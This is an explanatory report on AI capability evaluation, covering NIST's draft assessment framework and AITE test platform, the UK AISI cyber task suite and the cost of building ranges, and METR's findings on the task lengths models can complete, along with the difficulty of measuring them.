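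In August 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method for building assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says it is for organisations that want to build their own instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". The comment period closed on 6 October. According to NIST, the centre's November draft about uplift trials is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

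Tests go out of date so quickly that guidance recommending particular ones would be obsolete before it was final. NIST can probably be most useful by advising on margins of error, task checks and what to disclose, because that advice stays current much longer.

NIST also started its own test platform, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data in a closed environment that NIST controls. Every model gets the same data and scoring, and NIST (2026) says that nobody can use the data for training. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, runs the platform, according to the programme's road map.

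The platform doesn't yet test anything related to security. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The design would suit private cyber or biology questions, because the tester controls both the questions and the computers. It would deal with contamination but not saturation, since hidden questions also become too easy as models improve.

### What revision costs

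Replacing tasks makes past results harder to use for comparison, so AISI keeps a core of old tasks and adds new ones around it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 95 short tasks in the suite in spring 2026, and the suite had 96 by the summer. The 70 that AISI uses for historical comparisons include only eight at expert level, so solving one more raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. Those eight tasks will be the first part of the core to stop distinguishing between the best models, though the 18 tasks for technical non-experts probably distinguish between very few of them already.

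Computing time is a smaller expense than building a range. Ten attempts on a range with Opus 4.6 cost about $850. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models had beaten it by the time AISI first published results for the range. A short-lived test can still be worth the money if it gives defenders enough warning, but an institute that spends five months on each range needs to start building the next one before models beat the current one.

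When tests are private, outsiders can't look for broken tasks or repeat the measurements. America's classified tests are the extreme case. Publishing tasks once a test is retired would let others check past results at little risk, because the tasks no longer need to be kept out of training data. This would work for most capture-the-flag challenges but not for questions about biological weapons, which stay dangerous even after the test is retired.

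The time people need to set a baseline is the hardest burden to avoid. METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models now complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. These are new, harder tasks, mostly in software, with answers that a program or a person can check. The task length that models can handle at this success rate was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so human performance no longer marks the top of the scale.

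At that rate, models would reach tasks of 108 hours in a little over seven months. Timing one person on one such task would take almost three working weeks, and a reliable test needs many tasks and several people for each. Testers can choose shorter tasks, but the best models already pass most of those. Testers can also use long tasks without clear answers, such as open-ended research, where models are improving too, but experts must then judge the work, and they may disagree about how good it is.
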